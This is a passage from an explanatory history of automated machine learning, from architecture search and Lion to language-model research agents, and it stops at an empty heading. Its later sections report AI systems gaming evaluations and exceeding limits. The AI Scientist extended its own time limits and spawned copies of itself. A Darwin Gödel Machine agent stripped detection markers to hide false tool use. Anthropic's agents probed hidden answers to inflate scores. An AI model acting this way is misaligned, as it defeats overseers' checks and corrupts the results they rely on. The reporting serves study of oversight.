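
Researchers responded partly by building shared benchmarks. NAS-Bench-101, which Yang and colleagues recommended, is a table of many architectures and their accuracy after training. A researcher can run a search by looking up scores instead of training networks, so all methods are compared on the same search space and training recipe. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) combined benchmarks of this type, some of which predict scores instead of storing them, and let researchers simulate searches with little computation on an ordinary processor. This made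 repeated runs and random baselines practical for small groups.

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *CARL* (2025), which predicts an architecture's performance without training it, reports results on NAS-Bench-101, its successor NAS-Bench-201 and the DARTS space. On NAS-Bench-201 it needed to look up only 80 architectures, about a sixth as many as random search or regularised evolution. The benchmarks make comparisons fair, but years of work on the same tables can produce methods that suit those tables in particular, much as researchers can overfit a public test set.

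Other researchers enlarged the search space. *D-DARTS* (2021) argues that using only two types of cell restricts the variety of designs too much, and searches for a separate design for each cell. A larger space leaves more of the design to the search, but people can no longer rely on the space to rule out bad designs.

### Learning algorithms from basic mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), from Google, took this much further. Its search was given 65 basic mathematical operations, of the kind people typically learn by the end of high school, but no layers or training method. Each candidate is a short program with three parts. "Setup" prepares the memory, "Predict" produces an answer for one example, and "Learn" adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. The search uses regularised evolution and starts with empty programs.

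Only about one random program in ten million in this space was acceptable, even for the simple task of fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolutionary search found acceptable programs five times as often as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

In an early experiment, Real and colleagues generated data with a small neural network and ran an evolutionary search for a program that could learn to imitate it. When they scored programs on a single task, the winning program had the network's weights written into it, so it scored well without learning anything. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. When they scored programs on 100 tasks with different weights, memorising no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned by backpropagation, the standard method for training neural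 networks.

In the main experiments, the programs had to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. The researchers kept some pairs out of the search and used them to choose the best program. In 13 of 20 experiments, the chosen program beat a simple two-layer neural network on the unseen pairs. After further tuning, the best one classified 84.06% of the final test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for the neural network. These were small problems, and the search space couldn't express some techniques that leading image models relied on.

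The winning program was hard to read, so software first removed instructions that had no effect. Real and colleagues then rearranged the rest, worked out what each part did, and deleted parts one at a time to see whether accuracy fell. They also added parts to simpler programs to see whether the parts helped there.

Reading the code revealed a fault that did not show in the scores. Sometimes a program calculated an important setting, such as the learning rate, from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the search tasks but would have the wrong value on new ones. The researchers had to find these lines by hand and replace them with ordinary adjustable constants, a task they describe as time-consuming.

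Repeated runs helped separate useful discoveries from accidents. When programs had little time to train, a gradually falling learning rate appeared in all 30 runs, but in only 3 of 30 when they had more. People already used that technique and knew why it worked. On tasks with ten classes, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate from the average of the model's weights, and none of the comparison runs did. Real and colleagues could read the code that did this and show that the pattern was not an accident, but wrote that they did not know the reason for it.

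### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied program search to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. The search could rearrange low-level operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Of the random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% broke down within five minutes of training, so the team started evolution from copies of the Transformer itself. They tried about 25,000 candidates and retrained the best 100 to choose a winner.

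The winner, Primer, differed from the Transformer in many ways, and So and colleagues tested the changes separately. Some, such as multiplying certain values by −1.12, had no effect. Making two parts of the model share weights generally hurt performance. Another change helped small models of about 35 million parameters but was less useful in larger ones, and one worked only on text of a fixed length.

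Two changes helped most reliably. The first squares the output of ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, so an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3. The second adds a small filter to the part of the model that relates words to each other, so each position also takes in information from the positions just before it. The team named a Transformer with only these two changes Primer-EZ and recommended that other developers start with it.

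The researchers then tested Primer well beyond the search conditions, with models from 20 million to 1.9 billion parameters, three code libraries and several types of chip. At 500 million parameters, Primer matched a standard model while using 4.2 times less training computation. At 1.9 billion, it needed about a third of the usual amount. These tests were much more convincing than a score from the search, which had used only small models and short training runs.

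### Lion

An optimiser is the rule that turns each training step's measurements into changes to the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started from AdamW's code and used an evolutionary search to insert, delete and alter lines. Each candidate optimiser trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips. The search took about 3,000 chip-days.

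The researchers ran comparisons that much architecture search had lacked, and the results showed that the search method mattered in this case. A random search of over two million programs found nothing close to AdamW. Tuning AdamW's constants also did clearly worse than evolution, even with four times the compute.

The bigger difficulty was that the models people wanted to train could need more than 10,000 times as much compute as the ones in the search. Chen and colleagues tracked how the best programs did on a task about 500 times larger than the search task. In every run, results on the larger task eventually got worse while scores on the small task kept rising. In some runs this began after only 15% of the search. The search was overfitting to the choice of task, just as a search can overfit to validation data. To deal with this, the team moved programs that did well in the search to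 a task ten times larger than the search task, and moved only those that beat the baseline there to one 100 times larger.

The winning program then went through two rounds of simplification. Software deleted the redundant statements, which typically made up about 70% of a program by the end of a search, and left 12 lines. People did the rest:

- They deleted one line because the next step overwrote its result.
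- They deleted two more after finding that quality did not drop without them.
- They saw that three lines divided a number by its own size, which just gives its sign, +1 or −1.
- They merged two running averages into one.

The result was Lion. For a weight w with gradient g (how steeply the error rises as w increases) and running average m, it works as follows:

u = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

w ← w − η × (u + λ × w)

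m ← 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here η is the learning rate and λ controls how strongly the update pulls weights towards zero. If m is 0.02 and g is −0.1, the first line gives the sign of 0.008, so u is +1 and the weight goes down, even though the latest gradient alone would move it up.

Simplifying the discovered program into Lion took judgement as well as algebra. Merging the averages gives a constant of exactly 0.99 if the original constants are 0.9 and 1.1, but the search had found 0.899 and 1.109, which would give about 0.997 and a much longer memory. Lion is therefore similar but not identical to the discovered program, and evidence about the original would not automatically apply to it. The team's large tests used Lion.

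In those tests, Lion raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, by up to two percentage points for one family of models, and cut the training needed for an image generator by a factor of up to 2.3. Language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a very large data set, predicted text no better with Lion than with the standard optimiser, but did somewhat better on other language tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that Lion probably has no advantage when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples. Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

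### Why readable programs were easier to check

People could work out several of Lion's properties from its three lines before running it. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. In one case it trained a model on 8 chips, while AdamW needed at least 16. Every weight moves by the same amount, which usually makes the total step larger, so Lion needs a lower learning rate. The team used a tenth of the usual value in all three examples it lists.

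An optimiser can also be a neural network trained to produce the updates. A person can test such an optimiser but can't delete one line to see what that line does, or spot a constant that fits only the search tasks. Chen and colleagues note that these optimisers have not worked well on models much larger than the ones used to train them. A readable program still needs testing, since PowerSign and AddSign, two earlier automatically discovered optimisers with readable formulas, did worse than AdamW in Chen and colleagues' comparisons.

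Reading also worked because the programs were short and the researchers had only one winner to study. Nobody read the 200,000 to 300,000 programs that each Lion search generated. The researchers concentrated on the one they meant to use, and gave it far more attention than the researcher in the hospital example gave her winning model.

### Who held each decision

| Decision | Architecture search | AutoML-Zero | Primer and Lion |
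|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and score | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Data | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Search space | Researchers, in detail, including how cells fit together | Researchers, as a list of basic operations | Researchers, as a list of operations and a human-designed starting program |
| Proposing candidates | Software | Software | Software |
| Judging results | Software ranks; researchers retrain the winner, often without a fair baseline | Software ranks; researchers take the winner apart | Software ranks; researchers simplify the winner and test it at larger scale |
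| Release or scaling-up | People | People | People |

Software did more of the design than it had in hyperparameter tuning, but it did not completely take over the work in any additional row of the table. In the program searches, people no longer controlled the search space in detail, but they did more work to judge the result.

Some of this work is in regular use. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that companies routinely use architecture search to design networks that fit the limits of particular hardware. They also count Lion and Swish, an automatically discovered alternative to ReLU, among the field's successes. Swish was already part of the strongest standard Transformer that So and colleagues compared with Primer.

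Reviews of optimisers still routinely include Lion. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes its results as better than or comparable to the Adam family's on several large training tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) praises its readable rule but cautions that optimisers discovered on small models need especially careful validation at other sizes. Leading AI companies publish few details of their training, so it is hard to establish how often they use Lion or Primer's changes in their largest models.

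Newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve still evolve programs, but a language model now writes the changes that Lion's search made at random.

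## What people did by hand when they used AutoML tools

Most of the people who judged results in the last two periods had built the search software themselves. By 2019, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others were selling AutoML tools to customers who had not built the software. In four interview studies, researchers asked data scientists and other users what they used these tools for and what they still did by hand.

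*Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (Wang, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with IBM staff, most of whom had never tried an AutoML tool. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) and *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews only with people who had used one in their work. *Fits and Starts* (2021), by Crisan and Fiore-Gartland of the data-visualisation company Tableau, drew on interviews with users and non-users in organisations of many sizes.

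| Study | Participants | Experience with AutoML | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 data scientists at IBM | 5 had tried it; all saw a demonstration | They expected AutoML to assist them, with people still supplying knowledge of the subject |
| Xin and colleagues | 16 professionals and researchers, 2019 to 2020 | All had used it | They used it mainly to train models and did most other work by hand |
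| Crisan and Fiore-Gartland | 29 analysts and managers | 8 used it, 10 were experimenting, 11 did neither | They wanted both speed and human oversight and struggled to combine them |
| Sun and colleagues | 19 users, 2022 | All had used it | They worked around its limits and avoided it for some high-stakes tasks |

The samples are small, and the researchers found many participants through colleagues and personal contacts, so the interviews can show that a practice existed but not how common it was. Participants were also describing their own work, and may have made their checking sound more thorough than it was.

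### Work that stayed manual

People still had to turn a business problem into a goal that a program could score. A research manager in Sun and colleagues' study gave the example of a supply chain, where the model's goal has to include a sensible level of stock. He learned about such requirements from people in the industry, and said AutoML couldn't do this work. The goal was not always the most accurate model. A data scientist in healthcare told Wang and colleagues that hospitals preferred a model from the published literature even if the team could build a better one.

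Xin and colleagues' participants spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the tasks by hand. One difficulty was that the data didn't contain the knowledge needed to interpret them. Insurance claims, for example, list billing codes, and a single emergency department visit may appear as many different codes. Someone familiar with the system has to say which codes make up a visit. Language models can now write much of the code that cleans and reformats tables, so the manual share is probably lower today, but someone may still have to supply facts like these.

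Users also checked whether the results made sense. Several of Xin and colleagues' participants built a model by hand and compared it with the automated one. A software engineer in Sun and colleagues' study said her team calculated credit scores for a batch of customers with both the company's existing model and AutoML, and suspected a problem if the results differed a lot. This check is easy, but it can raise a false alarm when the new model is better, and it misses any error that both models share.

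People also checked for target leakage, where the data include information that gives away the answer but won't be available when the model is in use. In the hospital example, a column showing which X-rays a radiologist had already moved to the front of the queue would leak the answer. A data scientist at a travel company said AutoML detected leakage only if a column was about 99.99% correlated with the answer. A column with a 95% correlation would go undetected and inflate even the test score, as the metal letter did.

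Explaining models to other people was also partly manual. The travel company's tool generated the documentation needed for legal compliance, but the credit-score engineer redrew charts for clients because her tool's were "ugly, not informative, and not easy to understand". One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees won audiences over by describing real customers from the data, such as a 25-year-old who bought more shoes because she never missed her monthly run. Such a story can make people trust a model, but they learn very little from it about how often the model is wrong.

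### Why people stepped in

People did much of this manual work to supply knowledge that the software lacked, and some of it for accountability. Six of the 16 participants in Xin and colleagues' study went back to building models by hand for critical projects, because they had to justify the design and the model's decisions.

One of the six, a researcher working on brand logo recognition, rated AutoML fully transparent because it logged every run and let users inspect every architecture. But after looking at the architectures, the researcher still "got no idea what it's doing", and so would not approve such a model for real use.

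Other users wanted more control than commercial tools gave them. Some could not adjust the search or download the finished model, and a few companies built their own tools. Thirteen of Sun and colleagues' 19 participants worried about privacy. Some removed or masked personal details before uploading data, although this could make the model less accurate. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's participants also thought about regulators. One said that a company is at risk if it has no idea what a critical model's result means.

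AutoML sometimes produced better models than people built by hand. A biomedical researcher told Xin and colleagues that it had found models she would never have tried, and that they beat her usual choices. An IBM data scientist ran a tool on a problem he had already solved, got a better score, and rebuilt his original model using the tool's result as a guide. He then stopped using the tool, and wondered whether this was because it felt like cheating or because he was afraid of putting himself out of a job.

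Convenience also mattered, including to researchers. For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors at these two leading conferences how they set hyperparameters. Lindauer and colleagues cite the survey as one of several studies showing that AutoML had not fully reached the people who could benefit from it. They also cite Hasebrook and colleagues (2023), who found that practitioners often chose grid or random search over Bayesian optimisation because the simpler methods were easier to fit into their existing work.

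### Speed and oversight

The larger organisations in Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's study had invested in AutoML mainly to make their data scientists more productive. Some participants wanted the time saved to go into checking models, but checking is slow, and the push for speed affected it too. One participant saw plenty of room for human involvement but said that the steps where someone has to visualise something were "getting cut out as much as possible".

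Participants rarely used charts with AutoML, though charts are an obvious way to inspect an automated result quickly. Making a good chart often meant moving the results into a separate program after the analysis was finished, and few people wanted to spend the extra hours. The Tableau employees who reported this problem had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, since their company sells charting software.

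Many participants worried about how other people would use the tools. AutoML let business analysts build models without writing code or knowing much statistics. One participant compared making decisions with models one doesn't understand to "giving a loaded gun to a child", and wanted only data scientists to have access. A data scientist at IBM feared that an analyst would "just quickly produce something, thinking that's it".

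Data scientists have an interest in keeping this work for themselves, so their warnings need outside support. In a 2023 study by Zöller and colleagues, users with little knowledge of machine learning tended to overestimate how well they understood the model a tool proposed. Lindauer and colleagues cite this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much.

Restricting access can also mean that no model gets built. Another of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's participants said that colleagues with PhDs could always make better predictions than the analysts but were almost never free to make them, so the choice was often between an analyst's model and no model. A third participant thought 80% accuracy could be enough for many business uses. This argument is much stronger for a rough sales forecast than for a lending decision, and it depends on someone noticing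 when the model fails. Some participants doubted that analysts would know what to do if a forecast went wrong.

Some organisations reviewed models with a financial impact more strictly, but the number and variety of models made them hard to monitor. For most tasks, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland recommended partial automation, in which the user would oversee and steer the software without directing every step. They compared this to cruise control in a car. They thought existing tools tended to swing between doing everything and leaving everything to the user.

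### When nobody looked

Some users released models they had not examined closely. A product manager at a retailer, who used AutoML to detect fraudulent purchases, told Xin and colleagues about deploying the best algorithm "without really reading up all the details". The manager then had to go back to the documentation to explain a decision about a particular transaction to business colleagues.

A machine learning researcher at a social network had a system that trained new models in the background and could deploy one automatically if its results passed a threshold. In the earlier systems, people decided whether to release each model. Here a person only chose the threshold, and the software applied it to every later model. The researcher was still formally in charge, but a model could go into use without anyone looking at it. The threshold would not stop a model whose high score came from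 leaked data.

Sun and colleagues found that experienced users devised their own tests, while less experienced users relied more on what the tool displayed. The less experienced users therefore checked less, even though they were also less able to recognise a bad model.

Light checking was sometimes reasonable. Half of Xin and colleagues' participants used AutoML to build prototypes, which had no direct effect on customers. A bad prototype wastes some of the team's time, but it becomes dangerous if the team puts it into service without checking it again.

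### Displays and trust

*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more information helps people decide which models to trust. Its participants were 20 students with some experience of machine learning. Each student reviewed two packets of screenshots from a run of IBM's tool, which had produced four models for judging loan applications. Both packets gave the models' accuracy and other performance measures. One also included either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool created new data columns from existing ones.

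Only 3 of the 20 students said they would deploy one of the models after seeing the basic packet, compared with 16 after seeing the packet with the extra display. Their average trust in the tool rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and their rating of their own understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The type of display made no clear difference. Seven of the 10 students who saw the charts said they would deploy a model, as did 9 of the 10 who saw the diagram.

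The extra display did not improve the models, so it either corrected the students' excessive caution or misled them, depending on whether the models were good. Drozdal and colleagues measured how much the students trusted the tool but not whether that trust was justified, and they did not test the students' understanding. A stronger experiment would include a faulty model and check whether the display made people less willing to deploy it. Because each student saw both packets, some may have guessed that the fuller one was supposed to be better.

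The same students then sorted 27 pieces of information, each on its own card, by how important they were for trust. Performance scores came first. How the tool had split the data into training and test sets came 24th, although a score means little to someone who doesn't know whether the test data were kept separate. The two cards on hyperparameters came last, but two students said these would matter more in research than in a loan application.

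Crisan and Fiore-Gartland describe an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people lost confidence in a model after interacting with it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. Designers therefore can't treat rising trust in a tool as evidence that people are supervising it well.

### The call for human-centred AutoML

In 2024, Lindauer and colleagues, including two of auto-sklearn's developers, argued that their field had concentrated on accurate predictions and fast searches and neglected the people using the tools. A typical system takes the data, runs once and returns a single design. Users often discover what they need only after seeing a first result, but by then they have little chance to correct the goal or the search space.

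Some researchers have proposed tools that people could steer during the search. In one approach, an expert repeatedly picks the better of two candidate models, and the program estimates the expert's preferences from these choices. A doctor could then influence the goal without writing a scoring formula. The researchers also wanted tools to explain different things to different users. A doctor may need to understand the final model, while a machine learning researcher may care more about how each hyperparameter affected the results.

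All of this takes people's time. Lindauer and colleagues argue that the overall effort need not rise, because human knowledge and automated search complement each other, but they do not test this. In the interviews, busy users were already skipping steps that needed a person, which gives some reason for doubt. Some participants in Zöller and colleagues' study also felt overwhelmed by the amount of information in a tool designed to explain AutoML.

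Lindauer and colleagues suggested large language models as a simpler interface that would let users describe their goals and constraints in ordinary language. A radiologist, for example, could explain which missed diagnoses would do the most harm. But this interface would make it even easier for people to build models they couldn't evaluate, a problem the data scientists had worried about.

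## Language-model agents that run machine learning experiments, 2023 to 2026

The search that produced Lion altered code at random, and most of the programs it tried were useless. Language models can propose better changes because they are trained on large amounts of code and research. In 2023, Google DeepMind used one to write functions in an automated search for new mathematical results. Researchers soon gave such models more of the work, and by 2024 one system was running small machine learning projects from the idea to the finished paper.

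This created two problems for supervisors. The first is that nobody can list in advance what the software might try. The researcher in the hospital example could count her 100,000 possible designs, but an agent that writes code can change how a program loads the X-rays, the kind of error it tries to reduce, or anything else that code can express.

The other problem is that the agent may be able to change the evaluator. Vizier could not alter the program that scored its candidates, but an agent often works on the same computer as the scoring script and the test data. It could edit the script or copy test X-rays into the training set, on purpose or by mistake. People can prevent this if they anticipate it, for instance by keeping the test data on another machine.

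### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves programs by evolutionary search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used it to speed up encryption software, describes the set-up. A person writes instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt.
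2. Google's Gemini models read the prompt and propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a more powerful one supplies more considered suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the best correct programs to the database.

The database also keeps a variety of programs, because one that scores slightly lower now may lead to a better one later. For example, it can keep both the best short program and the best long one.

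People left more of the design to the system than in earlier searches. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, Kohli explains that users of the 2023 system had to supply a template for the algorithm, and that AlphaEvolve removed this restriction. Users still typically write the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and this can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

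Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies the operation had taken about 5% of that time. Work that had taken experts weeks now took days of automated experiments.

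The checks before use varied. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary parts of a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and VentureBeat reported that the chip's designers validated the change. Google DeepMind's announcement describes no similar approval for the Gemini improvement, although the company must have decided to use it. A faster multiplication routine is fairly easy to test automatically, because its answers should match the old routine's. AlphaEvolve's results are ordinary code that engineers can read. Google DeepMind cites this as an advantage of one of them, a scheduling rule that has run in its data centres for over a year.

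### The AI Scientist

AlphaEvolve needs a person to define the problem. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to automate that step and the rest of a research project in *The AI Scientist*. Their system, which the company Sakana AI developed with university researchers, started from a broad topic and a template. The template contained code that trained a small model, a script for drawing charts and the outline of a paper.

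The system generated ideas, searched the literature and discarded any that were too similar to published work. It then edited the code, ran up to five rounds of experiments and wrote a paper. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model with the highest average scores, it produced 154 ideas on three topics and completed 83 papers for less than $15 each.

Another language model reviewed the papers. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to a leading conference. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, close to the 66% for human reviewers at a similar conference. However, it accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. That error rate makes it a weak filter for a system that can write hundreds of papers a week.

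Lu and colleagues found many faults when they read the papers and code. An early version of the system sometimes invented a whole table of results. Some of its language-modelling ideas scored well only because they leaked information about the text the model was supposed to predict. The researchers advised people to check the code by hand before trusting any result, and to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas.

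When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until a person stopped it. Lu and colleagues had done little to isolate the system from the rest of the computer. They recommended running it in a strict sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, websites and computing resources a program can use.

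*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a template. It gets a simple version of an experiment working, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts to see which matter. It tries many versions at each stage, and a language model picks the one to continue with.

With the organisers' permission, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by their system to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They gave the system the workshop's theme, later asked for more practical topics, and received about 40 ideas. They chose three ideas, ran the system several times on each, and picked the best paper from each set. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance. The researchers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

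Yamada and colleagues describe the papers as fully autonomous because nobody edited the code, results or text. That is accurate for each run, but the researchers also played an important part by choosing among ideas and finished papers. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They were testing whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, so the experiment gives little idea of how often the system would succeed without their selection.

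The accepted paper also had a serious flaw. Yamada and colleagues inspected its code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. They report that the workshop's reviewers asked for a clearer rationale and broader experiments but did not mention the overlap. Peer reviewers usually judge the written paper rather than its code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new agent makes a change and tests the result. Its language model stays the same, and it can change only the code around the model, such as its tools for editing files and the steps it follows to solve a task.

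People supplied a simple first agent, the language model, the benchmark and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. This rule favours agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself. The copy attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The best performers attempt another 140. All working copies go into an archive, even those that score worse than their parents.

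After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, up from 20%. On 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 3.5 points, so luck does not explain the gain. The improvement also carried over to a second benchmark that the search had not used, where the agent solved 28.9% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

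No one approved individual changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, watched the scores and code changes, and kept a record of every version so they could trace problems to their source.

The researchers needed that record in a smaller experiment. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used, and they wanted the agent to fix this. They had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool, and a hidden program looked for copies of those markers in the model's own text. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two changes. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the hidden program could no longer detect false tool use. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67.

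An automatic ranking would have put the cheating agent first. Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem and published the code change that caused it. They also found that agents cheated less often, but still cheated, when they could not see the checking program.

Zhang and colleagues did not let their system change the rule for choosing agents, but some other systems give people less control over the search. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that keeps the evolutionary approach but judges agents partly by their descendants.

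### ASI-Arch and autoresearch

ASI-Arch (2025) applied language-model agents to the older problem of architecture search. Its developers supplied a human-designed network to improve on and a score that combined test results with a language model's rating of each design. The agents ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours. The developers reported 106 new high-performing designs for linear attention, which needs less computing than the standard operation for relating words to each other in a Transformer. Establishing how much the agents contributed requires not just a count of good designs but a comparison with simpler methods given the same amount of computing, as earlier work on architecture search found.

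AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much smaller system, autoresearch, in March 2026. The blog Garry's List describes its three main files. A person writes instructions for the agent in one, and the agent edits the training code in another. The third, which holds the data preparation and scoring code, stays fixed. The agent makes a change, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks the validation score, and keeps or discards the change. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight on a single GPU.

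In an earlier run on Karpathy's nanochat, a project for training small language models, agents made 110 code changes in 12 hours. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that these changes improved the validation score without slowing training.

A person who runs autoresearch overnight has much the same role as the hospital researcher with her tuning program. The tuning program returned five numbers, but autoresearch returns a modified program, so its user has to read the code to know what changed. The agent also compares about 100 attempts on the same validation data, which can inflate the final score. Five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training on that particular GPU, and these may not help a larger model.

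Karpathy expects the method to spread. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that a group of agents could work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". People would still have to check whether a better score on the metric meant a better model.

### Anthropic's test of training speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test, which the company runs with every release and has used to compare its models over time. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

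In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Because the task is the same each time, these results are good evidence that the models improved greatly at it. They do not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training 52 times faster, because the size of a speedup depends on how slow the original code is, and engineers have already worked hard on the code for large models. AlphaEvolve, for example, achieved a saving of only 1% on Gemini.

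The test needs very little supervision during a run because people set the goal and the correctness checks beforehand. If those checks miss an error, the fastest program may be one that skips necessary work.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic gave its agents a more open problem from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can study a version of this situation now by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The goal is to train the strong model to do better than its teacher, despite the teacher's mistakes.

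Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W).

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and S is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher by the method under test. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that brings S to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings S to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

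The researchers chose the problem, the PGR score, the two models and the data. Both models were small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

They then started nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own sandbox, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The correct answers stayed on a separate server, where agents could submit predictions for a PGR score as often as they liked. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

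The agents proposed the methods and designed the experiments. In one method, the strong model first judges each pair of replies itself. The program then estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's answers is to be correct, based on how confident the teacher was and whether the strong model agreed. It trains the strong model on the corrected answers, uses the trained model to improve the estimates, and repeats the process. This method had a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' methods, and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

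Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a small amount of human direction helped the agents. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the agents do worse, because they could not quickly test an idea before committing to a full experiment.

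The comparison with people was uneven. The two researchers spent a week tuning known methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents also had unlimited access to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

The researchers also applied two of the agents' methods to other data, in mathematics and coding, changing only the hyperparameters. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human result. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

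Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one with a PGR of 0.78, so they may never have tested the best method at production scale. They suspect that they set up the trial poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the models and data the agents had used.

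### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and used the results. Others trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score changed.

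Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game, but none of them had predicted these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around 10 over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

People did more in this project than set its direction, which Anthropic later called their only meaningful role in *When AI builds itself*. The researchers also checked how the agents had obtained the highest scores. Without that check, some of their results would have been false, which is why Anthropic's April summary calls human oversight essential.

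Published cases like these probably give an incomplete picture. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers mostly share such stories informally. It collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that exploited loopholes or found unexpected solutions, 16 of them previously unpublished. Because the collection selects surprising cases, it cannot show how often such behavior occurs.

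### The August 2026 study

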